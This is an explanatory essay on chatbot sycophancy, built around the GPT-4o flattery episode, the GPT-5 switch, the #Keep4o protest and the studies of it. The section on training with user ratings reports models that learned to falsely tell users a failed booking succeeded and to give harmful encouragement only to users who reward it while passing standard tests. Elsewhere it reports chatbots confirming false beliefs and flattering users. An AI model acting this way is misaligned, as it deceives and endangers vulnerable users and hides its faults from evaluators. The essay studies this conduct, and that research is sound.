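In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one that agreed with them, one that stayed impartial and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6 percent chose the agreeing version, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. They tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another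 version to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

In this study, the impartial version was less supportive than an ordinary chatbot because a second pass removed any validating language from its replies. Together, the three studies suggest that people like the support an ordinary chatbot already gives and miss it when a developer removes it, but that adding more brings little or no gain.

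If so, the experiments do not fully explain why HH beat the other candidates in April 2025. GG, the version it replaced, was already flattering. HH may have won partly because of other improvements, or ChatGPT users may react differently to praise for their own work than to praise for a task set by a researcher. OpenAI has not published the data needed to distinguish between these explanations.

### Weeks of use

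OpenAI blamed the April failure partly on short-term feedback, which raises the question of whether people tire of a sycophantic chatbot. In a three-week trial, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 people to one of four groups. Three groups discussed personal topics with an agreeing, impartial or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and the fourth used no chatbot.

Participants consistently rated conversations with the agreeing version as more helpful than those with the other versions. Their feeling that it understood them grew over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory between sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family.

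They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who had used the impartial version, at 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. The time they spent with others did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends, because lower satisfaction was associated with a narrower gap between how well people felt understood by the chatbot and by others. The effects are small, and the researchers chose topics where uncritical support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

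The trial is therefore only partial evidence against the idea that a longer test would have exposed HH, because all three versions had the same instructions on tone and differed only in whether they took the user's side. In April, people largely mocked the gushing tone, and users may tire of that faster than they tire of agreement.

Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had already studied emotional use of ChatGPT over a similar period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), they describe a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. On average, the heaviest users fared worst on these measures. The wider project included a survey of more than 4,000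 ChatGPT users.

This link does not show that heavy use made people worse off. The researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot more. The trial also did not compare a flattering chatbot with a frank one, so it cannot show what sycophancy contributed. But if the people who use a chatbot most are often those who are doing badly, a rise in the return rate that ChatGPT's product team was watching is weak evidence that the chatbot is serving them well.

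### Judgement on reflection

Researchers have rarely measured reflective judgement directly, but what people say they want before they use a chatbot provides some evidence. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they expected of AI. When Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what help they would want with a personal problem, participants looked to other people much more than to AI for emotional support and reassurance, and equally to both for practical advice. Yet when another group tried three chatbots, most chose the one that made them feel understood.

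*Who's in Charge?* (2026) searched real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than usual. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent a partner, relative or love interest a message that Claude had drafted or coached them on, and many soon regretted it.

In another group of about 50, users had adopted elaborate false beliefs that Claude had confirmed, and some cancelled subscriptions or ended relationships because of them. Most of these people expressed no regret, because they still held the belief. Such outcomes were very rare, but the contrast shows that reflective judgement can correct flattery only when the person finds out that the answer was wrong. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the affirming model as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

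This makes OpenAI's promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction less reassuring. A survey some weeks later might reveal regret about the message, but someone who still believes in a conspiracy would probably report being satisfied.

### Training on users' approval

The experiments so far concern people's reactions, but OpenAI's problem also depended on what a model learns from those reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), about five months before the April update. They trained small open models, mainly Meta's Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users, because testing such training on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical.

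After each round of training, the simulated users rated the updated model again. Within a few rounds, a model that had started out safe was encouraging drug use and violence when the user seemed to want encouragement. In another setting, the model had to book tickets through a tool that always failed. Users gave it poor ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

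In a more realistic version, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to tell the two groups apart from clues about the user and to give harmful answers only to the 2 percent. If a model talks to 100 such people and earns one point for each answer they like, it earns 98 points by giving everyone sound advice and 2 by giving everyone harmful encouragement. It earns all 100 by giving harmful encouragement only to the two who like it, so training on ratings favours that behaviour.

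This kind of fault is hard to find. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and the model that targeted 2 percent of users scored about the same as the original. An A/B test could also miss the fault.

Their attempts to fix the problem had mixed success. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's test scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, it stopped the lies and taught the model to talk people out of booking instead, which was harder to detect.

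The result shows what training on ratings can do, but not how often real users reward harmful answers. The researchers chose the 2 percent figure themselves, and some of their scenarios were deliberately artificial. OpenAI's thumbs data was also only one of many reward signals, and the others would have worked against such behaviour. But even a small fraction of real users could matter, since 2 percent of the 500 million people OpenAI estimated were using ChatGPT in spring 2025 would be 10 million.

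### Warmth and accuracy

Developers might want to remove a model's sycophancy but keep the friendly manner that users like. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested how easily the two can be separated in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026). They took conversations that ChatGPT users had donated and had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with instructions to keep the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

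The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of test questions, which covered medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their error rate rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, from starting rates between 4 and 35 percent. The abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, well above this average. The gap between the warm and original models widened to 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 when the user mentioned feeling sad. Warm models might therefore be least reliable with a sad user who holds a false belief.

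The researchers checked several other explanations. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them worse overall. Shorter answers accounted for little of the gap. Three models fine-tuned on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. Telling a model to be warm through its system prompt also tended to increase errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent.

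The finding depends partly on what counts as warmth. The rewritten replies contained validating language as well as empathy and informal phrasing, so the training may have taught the models some of the agreement that the tests measured. Cheng and colleagues separated warmth from agreement in one experiment. A friendly, human-sounding reply affected people's judgement of a dispute no more than a neutral one with the same verdict, so a warm reply can still deliver an unwelcome verdict. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest training models on examples from people who combine warmth with honesty, such as skilled therapists, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, but they tested neither idea. Their results suggest that making the model colder is an easier way to protect accuracy, but a developer who does that risks losing the users who came for the warmth.

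## August 2025: GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, and GPT-4o returns

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and began removing GPT-4o from the service. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. By 12 August, paying users had GPT-4o back.

### Thursday 7 August: the launch

The launch event began at 10 a.m. in San Francisco (17:00 UTC), according to *Release of GPT-5* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's community forum. The presenters described GPT-5 as a way to simplify a confusing model menu. Until then, paying users had to choose between ordinary models, which answer at once, and reasoning models, which work through a problem first. GPT-5 came with a router, also called the autoswitcher, that makes this choice for each message.

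Partway through the launch event, a presenter announced that OpenAI would retire all of ChatGPT's previous models and wanted to give them "a proper goodbye". According to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine transcript of the event, the presenter tested the writing of GPT-4o and GPT-5 by having each write a eulogy for the old models, including GPT-4o itself, and then read out lines from both. The presenter found GPT-4o's eulogy generic and GPT-5's more genuine and "emotionally resonant". OpenAI evidently did not expect many viewers to take the farewell seriously.

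OpenAI's release notes that day listed eight models for removal: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1-mini, o3, o3-pro, o4-mini and o4-mini-high. devicebase (2025), a site that collects software updates, has a copy of the original text. Old conversations also moved to GPT-5, so someone who reopened a months-old GPT-4o chat got replies from GPT-5.

The change reached the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans first. Enterprise customers had about a week longer, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is pulling older ChatGPT models following GPT-5 launch*. Paying users kept a model picker, but its main choices were now GPT-5 and GPT-5 Thinking, the version that always reasons. ChatGPT's voice mode still ran on GPT-4o, and developers could still use it through the API.

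OpenAI removed the older models from each ChatGPT account without notice, as soon as the account received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025, *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*). By contrast, it had publicly promised developers months of warning before withdrawing a model from the API.

### 8 to 12 August: the reversal

Complaints filled the r/ChatGPT forum on Reddit within hours. On Friday 8 August, Altman and members of the GPT-5 team answered questions there, and the return of GPT-4o was the most frequent subject, according to TechRadar's *'We hear you'*. When one user asked to keep GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 alongside GPT-5, Altman first replied that the company was looking into it and asked whether GPT-4o alone would be enough. This exchange appears in aggregoctt's *The GPT-5 rollout has been a big mess*, a repost of an Ars Technica article.

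Altman announced the decision on Reddit at about 11:54 a.m. San Francisco time, just under 26 hours after the launch event began. "ok, we hear you all on 4o", he wrote. He said OpenAI would bring the model back for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it". He repeated the promise on X the same day, in a list of rollout changes that Willison (2025) reproduced.

Press accounts date the reversal differently. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* puts it 24 hours after the removal, Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* puts Altman's announcement on Sunday 10 August, and *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) puts it "just days after". Altman's own statements show that he promised to bring GPT-4o back on Friday 8 August. Access followed in stages. By 9 August, users could turn older models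 back on in ChatGPT's settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman responds to GPT-5 backlash, outlines next steps* (2025). BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* says Plus subscribers got GPT-4o over the weekend. On Tuesday 12 August, Altman announced that it was back in the model picker by default for all paid users, and promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

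Subscribers to the more expensive plans may have lost little. BGR describes Plus as the plan that was not supposed to keep the older models, and one Plus subscriber complained on X that they couldn't switch back because of their plan. Free users had no access to any older model, as Storyboard18's *'We hear you'* (2025) noted on 11 August, and Tuesday's change did not include them.

### Five complaints

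OpenAI was dealing with several complaints at once, and only some of them had anything to do with flattery.

The best-known complaint was the loss of warmth. One user quoted in Language Log's *Baby talk* felt "like a buddy of mine has been replaced by a customer service representative". Platformer reported on a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and very dark periods. Not all of this grief was for GPT-4o. The user quoted in VentureBeat mourning "my only friend" was writing about GPT-4.5, which OpenAI later restored only to Pro subscribers, at $200 a month.

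Others minded the loss of choice. They had used different models for different jobs, or had built their workflows around one model's habits. Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected dozens of reactions in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, quotes a user who relied on o3 for hard problems and GPT-4.5 for conversations about song lyrics, and did not want one model for both. A warmer GPT-5 would not have satisfied this user. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), a study of the protest on X, also treats the removal of choice as a main reason private grievances became a public campaign.

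Usage limits were also low in the first days, and Mowshowitz thought many people mistook these temporary limits for permanent ones. The autoswitcher was broken for much of launch day, which Altman said made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". It was erratic even when it worked. Ethan Mollick, a business professor with early access, found that GPT-5 classed a problem he gave it as easy about two-thirds of the time. People who complained about GPT-5 that week may therefore have been using quite different models.

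Finally, users complained that replies had become shorter and sometimes left out important information. This complaint overlaps with the one about warmth, because a one-line reply can seem cold regardless of its content.

OpenAI dealt with the faults fastest:

| Complaint | What OpenAI did by 12 August | Who benefited |
|---|---|---|
| Lost warmth | Restored GPT-4o and promised to make GPT-5 warmer | Paying users, until the promised change |
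| Lost choice | Restored GPT-4o, and put o3 and GPT-4.1 behind a setting | Paying users |
| Lower usage limits | Doubled GPT-5 limits for Plus, then allowed 3,000 GPT-5 Thinking messages a week | Paying users |
| Faulty autoswitcher | Repaired it, adjusted how it chooses, showed which model had answered and added manual settings | Anyone who used GPT-5 |
| Shorter answers | Announced nothing specific | Only people who could go back to an older model |

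### Blind comparisons

The protests showed that some people cared a great deal about GPT-4o, but not how many people would prefer its answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two tests in the weeks after the launch addressed that question.

The more careful one came from Surge AI, a company that supplies human ratings to AI developers. In it, 490 paid raters spent a total of 750 hours on 850 conversations. Each rater wrote a prompt on a subject where personality matters, such as venting or advice about a sensitive problem, and saw replies from both models under random labels. Raters preferred GPT-4o in 48 percent of conversations and GPT-5 in 43 percent, with 9 percent tied.

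Surge AI first called this preference slight, then "clear" in its conclusion, but "slight" is more accurate. Excluding ties, raters preferred GPT-4o in about 408 conversations and GPT-5 in about 366. If they had no preference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in eight, and more often if some raters' conversations were alike. Surge AI also favoured GPT-4o by leaving out science, mathematics and difficult reasoning.

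The raters marked GPT-4o down for sycophancy in 9 percent of cases and GPT-5 in 2 percent. In one example, GPT-4o told a person who kept failing at dating "you're worthy of love, just as you are", while GPT-5 suggested asking trusted friends for feedback. That rater chose GPT-5. Another felt that GPT-4o had noticed a vulnerability in the prompt that GPT-5 missed. The raters flagged more than half of both models' replies as robotic. GPT-5 seemed the better listener because it asked follow-up questions, although these tended to be formulaic.

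The other test was a website built by an anonymous developer who posts as @flowersslop. Visitors chose between two unlabelled answers for 5, 10 or 20 rounds and then learned which model they had favoured. VentureBeat reported that a slight majority of the people who posted their results preferred GPT-5. People who used chatbots for emotional support or creative work often chose GPT-4o.

This result is much weaker, because VentureBeat had only the scores that visitors chose to publish, not a count of votes. The developer also told both models to give short answers without formatting, so that visitors could not recognise them by style. That made the blind test fairer but removed much of what people were complaining about, including length. Mowshowitz, who disliked GPT-4o, took the test and chose GPT-5 by 11 to 9, often finding the two answers nearly the same.

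A larger set of votes, more than 49,000 across the two models, comes from LM Arena's October 2025 ranking for questions about images. It listed GPT-4o at 1,234 points and GPT-5's chat version at 1,212. Under the usual formula for such scores, a 22-point lead means winning about 53 percent of direct comparisons. Because the votes covered only image questions, they provide little evidence about warmth.

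The comparisons suggest that people were divided almost evenly on single answers and short conversations. They could not measure what the most upset users had lost, because a rater trying both models for the first time has no history with either, and neither test used ChatGPT's memory. An even split is also compatible with a fierce protest if most users hardly care which model they get and a minority care very much.

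### Altman on attachment

Altman wrote during the rollout that OpenAI "for sure underestimated" how much some features of GPT-4o meant to people, even though GPT-5 did better in most ways. Some users want cold logic, he wrote, and others want warmth and "a different kind of emotional intelligence". In the long term, he wanted to let people customise the chatbot more while "still encouraging healthy use".

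Altman went further in a longer post on X, writing that people's attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technology. In the same sentence, as quoted in Mint's *Sam Altman warns some ChatGPT users are using AI in ‘self-destructive ways’* (2025), he called it a mistake to suddenly remove models that people depended on "in their workflows". The users he mentioned there were those who had lost a working tool.

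The rest of Altman's post was about harm. He wrote that OpenAI had been following attachment for about a year and did not want ChatGPT to reinforce the beliefs of fragile users prone to delusion. Most users can tell role-play from reality, he wrote, but a small percentage cannot. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduced the passage in which Altman called delusion the extreme case, where it is "pretty clear what to do". Subtler cases worried him more. Many people use ChatGPT as a sort of therapist or life coach, which he thought could be very good for them, but a user might also feel better after every conversation while ChatGPT gradually led them away from their long-term well-being. *Psychiatrist warns of AI-driven delusions as OpenAI's Sam Altman admits risks*, in The Decoder, reported that he thought it could be great for people to trust ChatGPT with their most important decisions,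 but that the prospect made him "uneasy".

Altman's guiding principle was to "treat adult users like adults", which would sometimes mean pushing back to make sure they were getting what they really wanted. This is hard to apply to the case he described, because users who feel helped while the chatbot harms them have no reason to complain. Yet Altman had said that usage would decide how long GPT-4o stayed, and usage could not identify the users he was worried about, just as the return rate that had favoured HH in April could not.

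In a later interview with Platformer, Altman said that OpenAI had "definitely screwed some things up in the rollout". The company had assumed that nearly everyone would welcome an upgrade and had not considered users' parasocial relationships with its models, which are one-sided, like those some fans have with celebrities. He thought that only "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships, and he did not grieve for GPT-4o himself. But ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, so even one in a thousand would be 700,000 people.

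An OpenAI employee known online as Roon found the protest disturbing because he had received many messages asking for GPT-4o's return that GPT-4o had clearly written.

### Why OpenAI replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI gave three main reasons for preferring the new model. According to *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), GPT-5 was more capable, and its answers were about 45 percent less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error when both could search the web. OpenAI said it was also simpler to use. Willison agreed that the old model menu was notoriously bad and that many people had stayed on GPT-4o, by then over a year old, only because it was the default.

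The third reason was sycophancy. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, OpenAI measured a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent. It conceded that such reductions can lower user satisfaction, but said it had made other gains. It also launched four optional personalities and said they all met its standard on sycophancy. One of them, Listener, was an alternative for people who missed the warmth, and free users could choose it too.

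Cost was probably another reason, although the evidence for it is indirect. A router that sends easy questions to a cheap model saves computing power, and some users suspected that this was its real purpose. Mowshowitz thought that GPT-5's curt manner probably had something to do with cutting costs. Altman said that only Pro subscribers would get GPT-4.5 back because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models. Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) argued in *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp* that OpenAI had designed the release for its 700 million free users, from whom it hoped to earn money indirectly, rather than for its paying enthusiasts. However, GPT-5 also gave free users some access to OpenAI's best reasoning, which takes more computing power than a quick answer. OpenAI's announcement gave no figures for the cost of running either model.

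### Was it a safety correction?

Some observers saw the protest as a sign that OpenAI had fixed a real problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented that he would expect such a protest if OpenAI had made progress against sycophancy and manipulation. If it had, he thought, the company had chosen rightly. Mowshowitz wished in theory that OpenAI had stood its ground, but accepted that it had little choice after the backlash.

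But a broken router, tight limits and the overnight loss of eight models, all within the same two days, could also explain the protest. One Reddit user, whom Mowshowitz quotes with some scepticism, objected that people wanted GPT-4o back because it was better at creative work, not because they wanted praise.

There is good evidence that safety influenced the design of GPT-5. OpenAI had trained it against sycophancy, and a few days before the launch it admitted in another post, which Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes fallen "short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". The same post announced that ChatGPT would soon help users think through questions such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of answering them directly.

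The evidence that safety was the reason for *removing* GPT-4o is much weaker. A company has legal reasons not to call its own product unsafe, so OpenAI's actions are a better guide than its statements. It kept GPT-4o in voice mode and the API, and let Enterprise customers use it for another week. It removed o3 and GPT-4.1 at the same time, although neither was known for flattery. The safety segment of the launch event covered models that misreport their own work and requests for dangerous information, and did not mention sycophancy. When users protested, Altman agreed to restore the model in about a day, with no new safeguard in either announcement. OpenAI also made the model's return depend on how many people used it, which would be unlikely if it had withdrawn the model as dangerous.

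The removal was therefore mainly a product decision, though it also reduced flattery. Its suddenness may itself have done harm. Casey Fiesler, a professor whose comments Willison reports, saw an ethical difficulty, because ChatGPT should be more careful with people who rely on it for life advice, but those people could suffer if that help disappeared without warning.

The restoration brought back the more flattering model only for paying users. Mowshowitz wrote that 98 percent of ChatGPT users do not pay. By that figure, about 14 million of the 700 million weekly users could choose GPT-4o again, while everyone else stayed on the less sycophantic model. However, the people most attached to GPT-4o had the strongest reason to pay for it, so its return probably reached many of the users Altman was most worried about. His other concession, a warmer GPT-5, would also affect users who did not pay.

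## Who protested, and what they asked for

OpenAI gave paying users GPT-4o back within five days, but the campaign to keep the model, under the hashtag #Keep4o, went on for months. Lai read campaign posts from the first nine days, Wu classified eight months of them, and Naito compared Japanese and English reactions. Their counts give some idea of how much of the protest was about losing a companion and how much was about how OpenAI had treated its customers.

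### The first nine days

Lai collected the public English posts containing #keep4o that appeared on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Removing duplicates left 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. About 40 percent were replies, more than a third of them to Altman. Two coders read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained, such as treating the chatbot as a companion or using it to automate work. A post could have several themes or none.

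In about 27 percent of the posts (402), the writer showed relational attachment, treating GPT-4o as something like a friend or partner. About 13 percent (192) showed what Lai calls instrumental dependency, or reliance on the model as a tool, and 6 percent showed both. Almost 60 percent of the posts had none of the ten themes.

The 27 percent figure is probably too low by the study's own definitions. One theme the study lists under relationships covers people who saw GPT-4o as more than a tool and expected it to understand them. That theme applied to 489 posts, or 33 percent of the total, so the 27 percent must leave it out.

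The count of 192 posts showing dependence on GPT-4o as a tool is probably too high. Only 55 posts were coded for productivity and automation, and one for over-reliance in decisions, so most of the 192 must come from a theme called personal relevance, which covers feeling validated and understood. Some people did lose a working tool, and one user called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". But fewer than 4 percent of all the posts were clearly about getting work done.

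The coders agreed on about 95 percent of their decisions, mostly because the themes were rare and both usually marked them absent. Their agreement averaged 0.51, which is only moderate, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

Lai also used lists of phrases to study why private losses had turned into public demands. Lai used one list to score how strongly a post complained of lost choice, from 0 for no mention to 3 for words of coercion such as "forced". Lai used a second list to find language about rights and a third to find expressions of grief or betrayal.

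Posts that mentioned lost choice were 1.85 times as likely as other posts to use the language of rights (27.7 percent against 14.9 percent), with a plausible range of 1.28 to 2.68. For grief, the ratio was 1.44, with a range of 0.91 to 2.28, which includes both no difference and a doubling. The study therefore found a link between lost choice and rights, but could not tell whether there was one with grief.

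Of the 31 posts that described coercion, 16 (51.6 percent) made claims about rights. Only 6 of the 41 posts that said the choice was gone but did not describe coercion made such claims, about the same rate as in the rest of the sample. Lai calls the pattern suggestive. A few prolific accounts could have produced it, since the ten most active wrote 28 percent of all the posts and one account wrote 79 posts.

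Some of the link may also come from overlap between the phrase lists. "Removed without consent" is an example of coercive language and "consent" is an example of rights language, so a single phrase could count as both.

The list for lost choice also found only about a tenth of the posts in which human coders saw that complaint. Its hit and error rates imply that the coders saw it in about 665 posts, or 45 percent of the sample. This count is broad because it includes people who complained only that the change was sudden. Even so, in the first days lost choice was probably a more common complaint than the loss of a companion.

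### Eight months of posts

Wu, an independent researcher, collected 61,846 original posts with the same hashtag, leaving out replies and reposts. The posts came from 6,270 accounts, were in 38 languages, and dated from 1 August 2025 to 31 March 2026. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, classified the 57,419 posts that had enough text, using definitions Wu had written.

About 40 percent of these posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for opposing a change to it. Each post could have up to two reasons, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

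| Reason | Posts | Share of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 8,403 | 36.7% |
| Style of conversation and quality of answers | 7,002 | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 6,691 | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 6,448 | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 5,763 | 25.2% |
| Personal support with tasks, and shared history | 2,597 | 11.4% |
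| Other | 365 | 1.6% |

Just over a third of the posts that gave a reason cited the relationship with GPT-4o, the most common reason. Practical help and companionship often overlapped. Of the posts that cited help with work, study or daily life, or a history of working together, 63 percent also cited trust or the relationship. Of the main reasons, rights was the one most often cited alone.

Wu coded what people asked for separately. About 48 percent of the classified posts made at least one demand.

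| Demand | Posts | Share of the 27,560 posts that made a demand |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI should explain its decisions and answer for them | 12,748 | 46.3% |
| Restore or keep access to GPT-4o | 11,613 | 42.1% |
| Stop or reverse changes to the model's behaviour | 5,746 | 20.8% |
| Let users choose their model and refuse to be moved | 5,463 | 19.8% |
| Stop stigmatising users and their relationships with AI | 3,563 | 12.9% |
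| Recognise the rights and welfare of users or of AI | 3,371 | 12.2% |
| Make transitions fair, with notice and adequate replacements | 3,203 | 11.6% |
| Preserve the model for the long term, for example through open weights | 976 | 3.5% |
| Other | 377 | 1.4% |
| Pay compensation or offer another remedy | 311 | 1.1% |

Only 5,132 posts asked solely for access to GPT-4o. About three times as many made other demands without asking for access, and hardly anyone asked for money. One reason so many posts didn't ask for access is that GPT-4o was available to paying users for most of this period, and by autumn they were also objecting to OpenAI's practice of passing sensitive conversations to another model.

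These tables need some caution, because Wu had checked only the coding of reasons, by comparing the answers of five language models and one person on 200 posts. On the six main reasons, the person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Wu had not checked the coding of demands this way. It is reasonable to conclude that accountability and access were the main demands, but not that one was four percentage points more common than the other.

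The percentages also measure posts rather than people. The average account wrote almost ten posts, and Wu does not report how unevenly the posts were spread across accounts. If 100 accounts had each written 100 posts, they would have written 16 percent of the sample. A few committed campaigners who kept demanding explanations could have put accountability at the top of the table even if most participants only wanted their model back.

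### Japanese and English reactions

In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 public posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, the first two days after the launch. Of these, 74 were in Japanese and 76 in English. Over 90 percent came from X, and the rest were from Reddit and YouTube comments. Naito and GPT-5 independently sorted the posts into six categories, and Naito settled the disagreements.

Japanese speakers expressed emotional attachment in 58 of 74 posts (78 percent), and English speakers did so in 29 of 76 (38 percent). The English posts included more insults, jokes and criticism of OpenAI. Naito suggests the difference is cultural, because people in Japan tend to define themselves through their relationships, while people in Western countries tend to see themselves as independent.

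A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the way the posts were coded may have widened it. The coding rules assigned posts with an ambiguous emotional tone to the more emotional category, and such posts were more common in Japanese. Almost a third of the English posts, many of them memes and in-jokes, were coded as unclassifiable. Excluding unclassifiable posts in both languages changes the figures to 91 and 56 percent, which is still a large gap.

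The reported agreement between the two coders is also too high. They disagreed on 27 of the 150 posts, so they agreed on 82 percent, but Naito reports 0.82 for a statistic that corrects for chance. The corrected value must be lower, probably around 0.7.

The cultural explanation is untested. Nobody measured how the writers saw themselves, and language is only a rough guide to where someone lives. People who post about ChatGPT on X in Japan may also differ from those who post in English in their age, how they use the chatbot, or what they expect from a post. Still, the study suggests that English-only samples, such as Lai's, may understate how often people grieved.

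### The people who did not post

The largest study covered 6,270 accounts, about nine for every million of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users. Lai and Wu also began with a hashtag that calls for keeping GPT-4o, so most people in their samples wanted to keep it. The samples can show why campaigners wanted the model and what else they wanted, but not what share of users agreed with them.

Users who stayed silent may have preferred GPT-5 or never noticed the change. Some may have cancelled their subscriptions. Others may have been as attached as the campaigners but too embarrassed to say so publicly, so the posts could understate or exaggerate attachment. The studies also do not separate paying customers from free users, although only paying customers got the model back. The near-even split in Surge AI's blind comparison is a better guide to the typical user's preference.

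Some users may also have had a chatbot help write their posts. Roon, the OpenAI employee, complained about private messages that GPT-4o had clearly written, and campaigners could have drafted public posts the same way. Lai kept posts from automated accounts, while Naito removed posts that looked AI-generated. Someone can sincerely mean a post that a chatbot helped write, but its emotional language is weaker evidence of how that person feels.

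None of the three studies had a category for flattery. The closest were feeling validated, in Lai's list, and the style of conversation, in Wu's, but both would include users who liked GPT-4o's patience as well as those who liked being told that every idea was brilliant. The studies therefore don't show how many campaigners were defending the behaviour that OpenAI had set out to reduce. In Wu's sample, though, about 69 percent of the posts that gave a reason cited neither the style of conversation nor the quality of the answers.

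### Exit, voice and reactance

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when a company's service gets worse, customers can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Customers who can easily find a substitute have less reason to complain. According to Lai, the #Keep4o campaigners complained because they saw no way to leave.

Switching to another company's chatbot was hard partly because many people had organised their work or study around ChatGPT. The rest of the difficulty came from how people thought about their companions. If a companion consists of a name, a personality and a set of shared memories, its user can copy the old conversations into another chatbot and carry on. But no competitor can supply a companion that is GPT-4o itself. One user who had named the chatbot Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Someone who thinks this way can get the companion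 back only by persuading OpenAI, so protest is a sensible strategy as well as an expression of grief.

Wu's figures fit this explanation. Only 2.3 percent of the classified posts were mainly about switching to another model or finding another way to carry on, although 28 percent of the posts that gave a reason said that nothing could replace GPT-4o.

But #keep4o posts are a poor source on users who left, because those who had happily moved to another chatbot had little reason to use the hashtag. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) searched five Reddit forums about AI companions and chatbots for posts about losing or leaving one, and read about 800 of them closely. It found, by contrast, that many users thought of the companion as separate from the model that produced it. Some tried to transfer its "essence" to another service, using chat logs and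 descriptions of its personality. One wrote that a companion who had started on GPT was now running in Kindroid, a companion app.

Only a small minority thought that the companion and the model were the same thing. One of them had "an entire AI family" in GPT-4o and had concluded that GPT-5 would have all the family's memories but would not be the same beings.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew most of their posts from a forum for Character.AI, a different service, so this group may not be as small among GPT-4o users. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), a study of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, describes some members who had moved their companions successfully and one who thought it would be almost impossible to transfer theirs to GPT-5. Most likely, people who could imagine moving their companion often did so quietly, and those who could not were over-represented in the protest.

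One psychological explanation for the anger is reactance. According to Jack Brehm's 1966 theory, people who lose a freedom they thought they had are motivated to get it back, and may resist, look for workarounds or recruit others. This implies that how a company makes a change matters as well as the change itself. A user who chooses to try GPT-5 and dislikes it can switch back, but one who finds GPT-4o gone has lost the choice as well as the model.

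Lai thinks something like reactance was at work, because the posts that described coercion were the most likely to claim rights. The evidence is thin, since it consists of 16 posts, and people who were already angry may have used both kinds of language without either causing the other. To test the idea, the study would have needed a comparison group of users who lost the same model more gently, for example with notice or a period when both models were available.

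If reactance contributed, part of the demand for GPT-4o came from the way OpenAI removed it, and the strength of the protest would overstate how much people preferred GPT-4o's manner to GPT-5's. OpenAI could have learned more about that preference by offering both models from the start and seeing which one people chose.

### Replika and Soulmate

Two companion apps had gone through similar episodes in 2023. One was Replika, whose chatbot can act as a friend or romantic partner. On 3 February, the Italian data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere.

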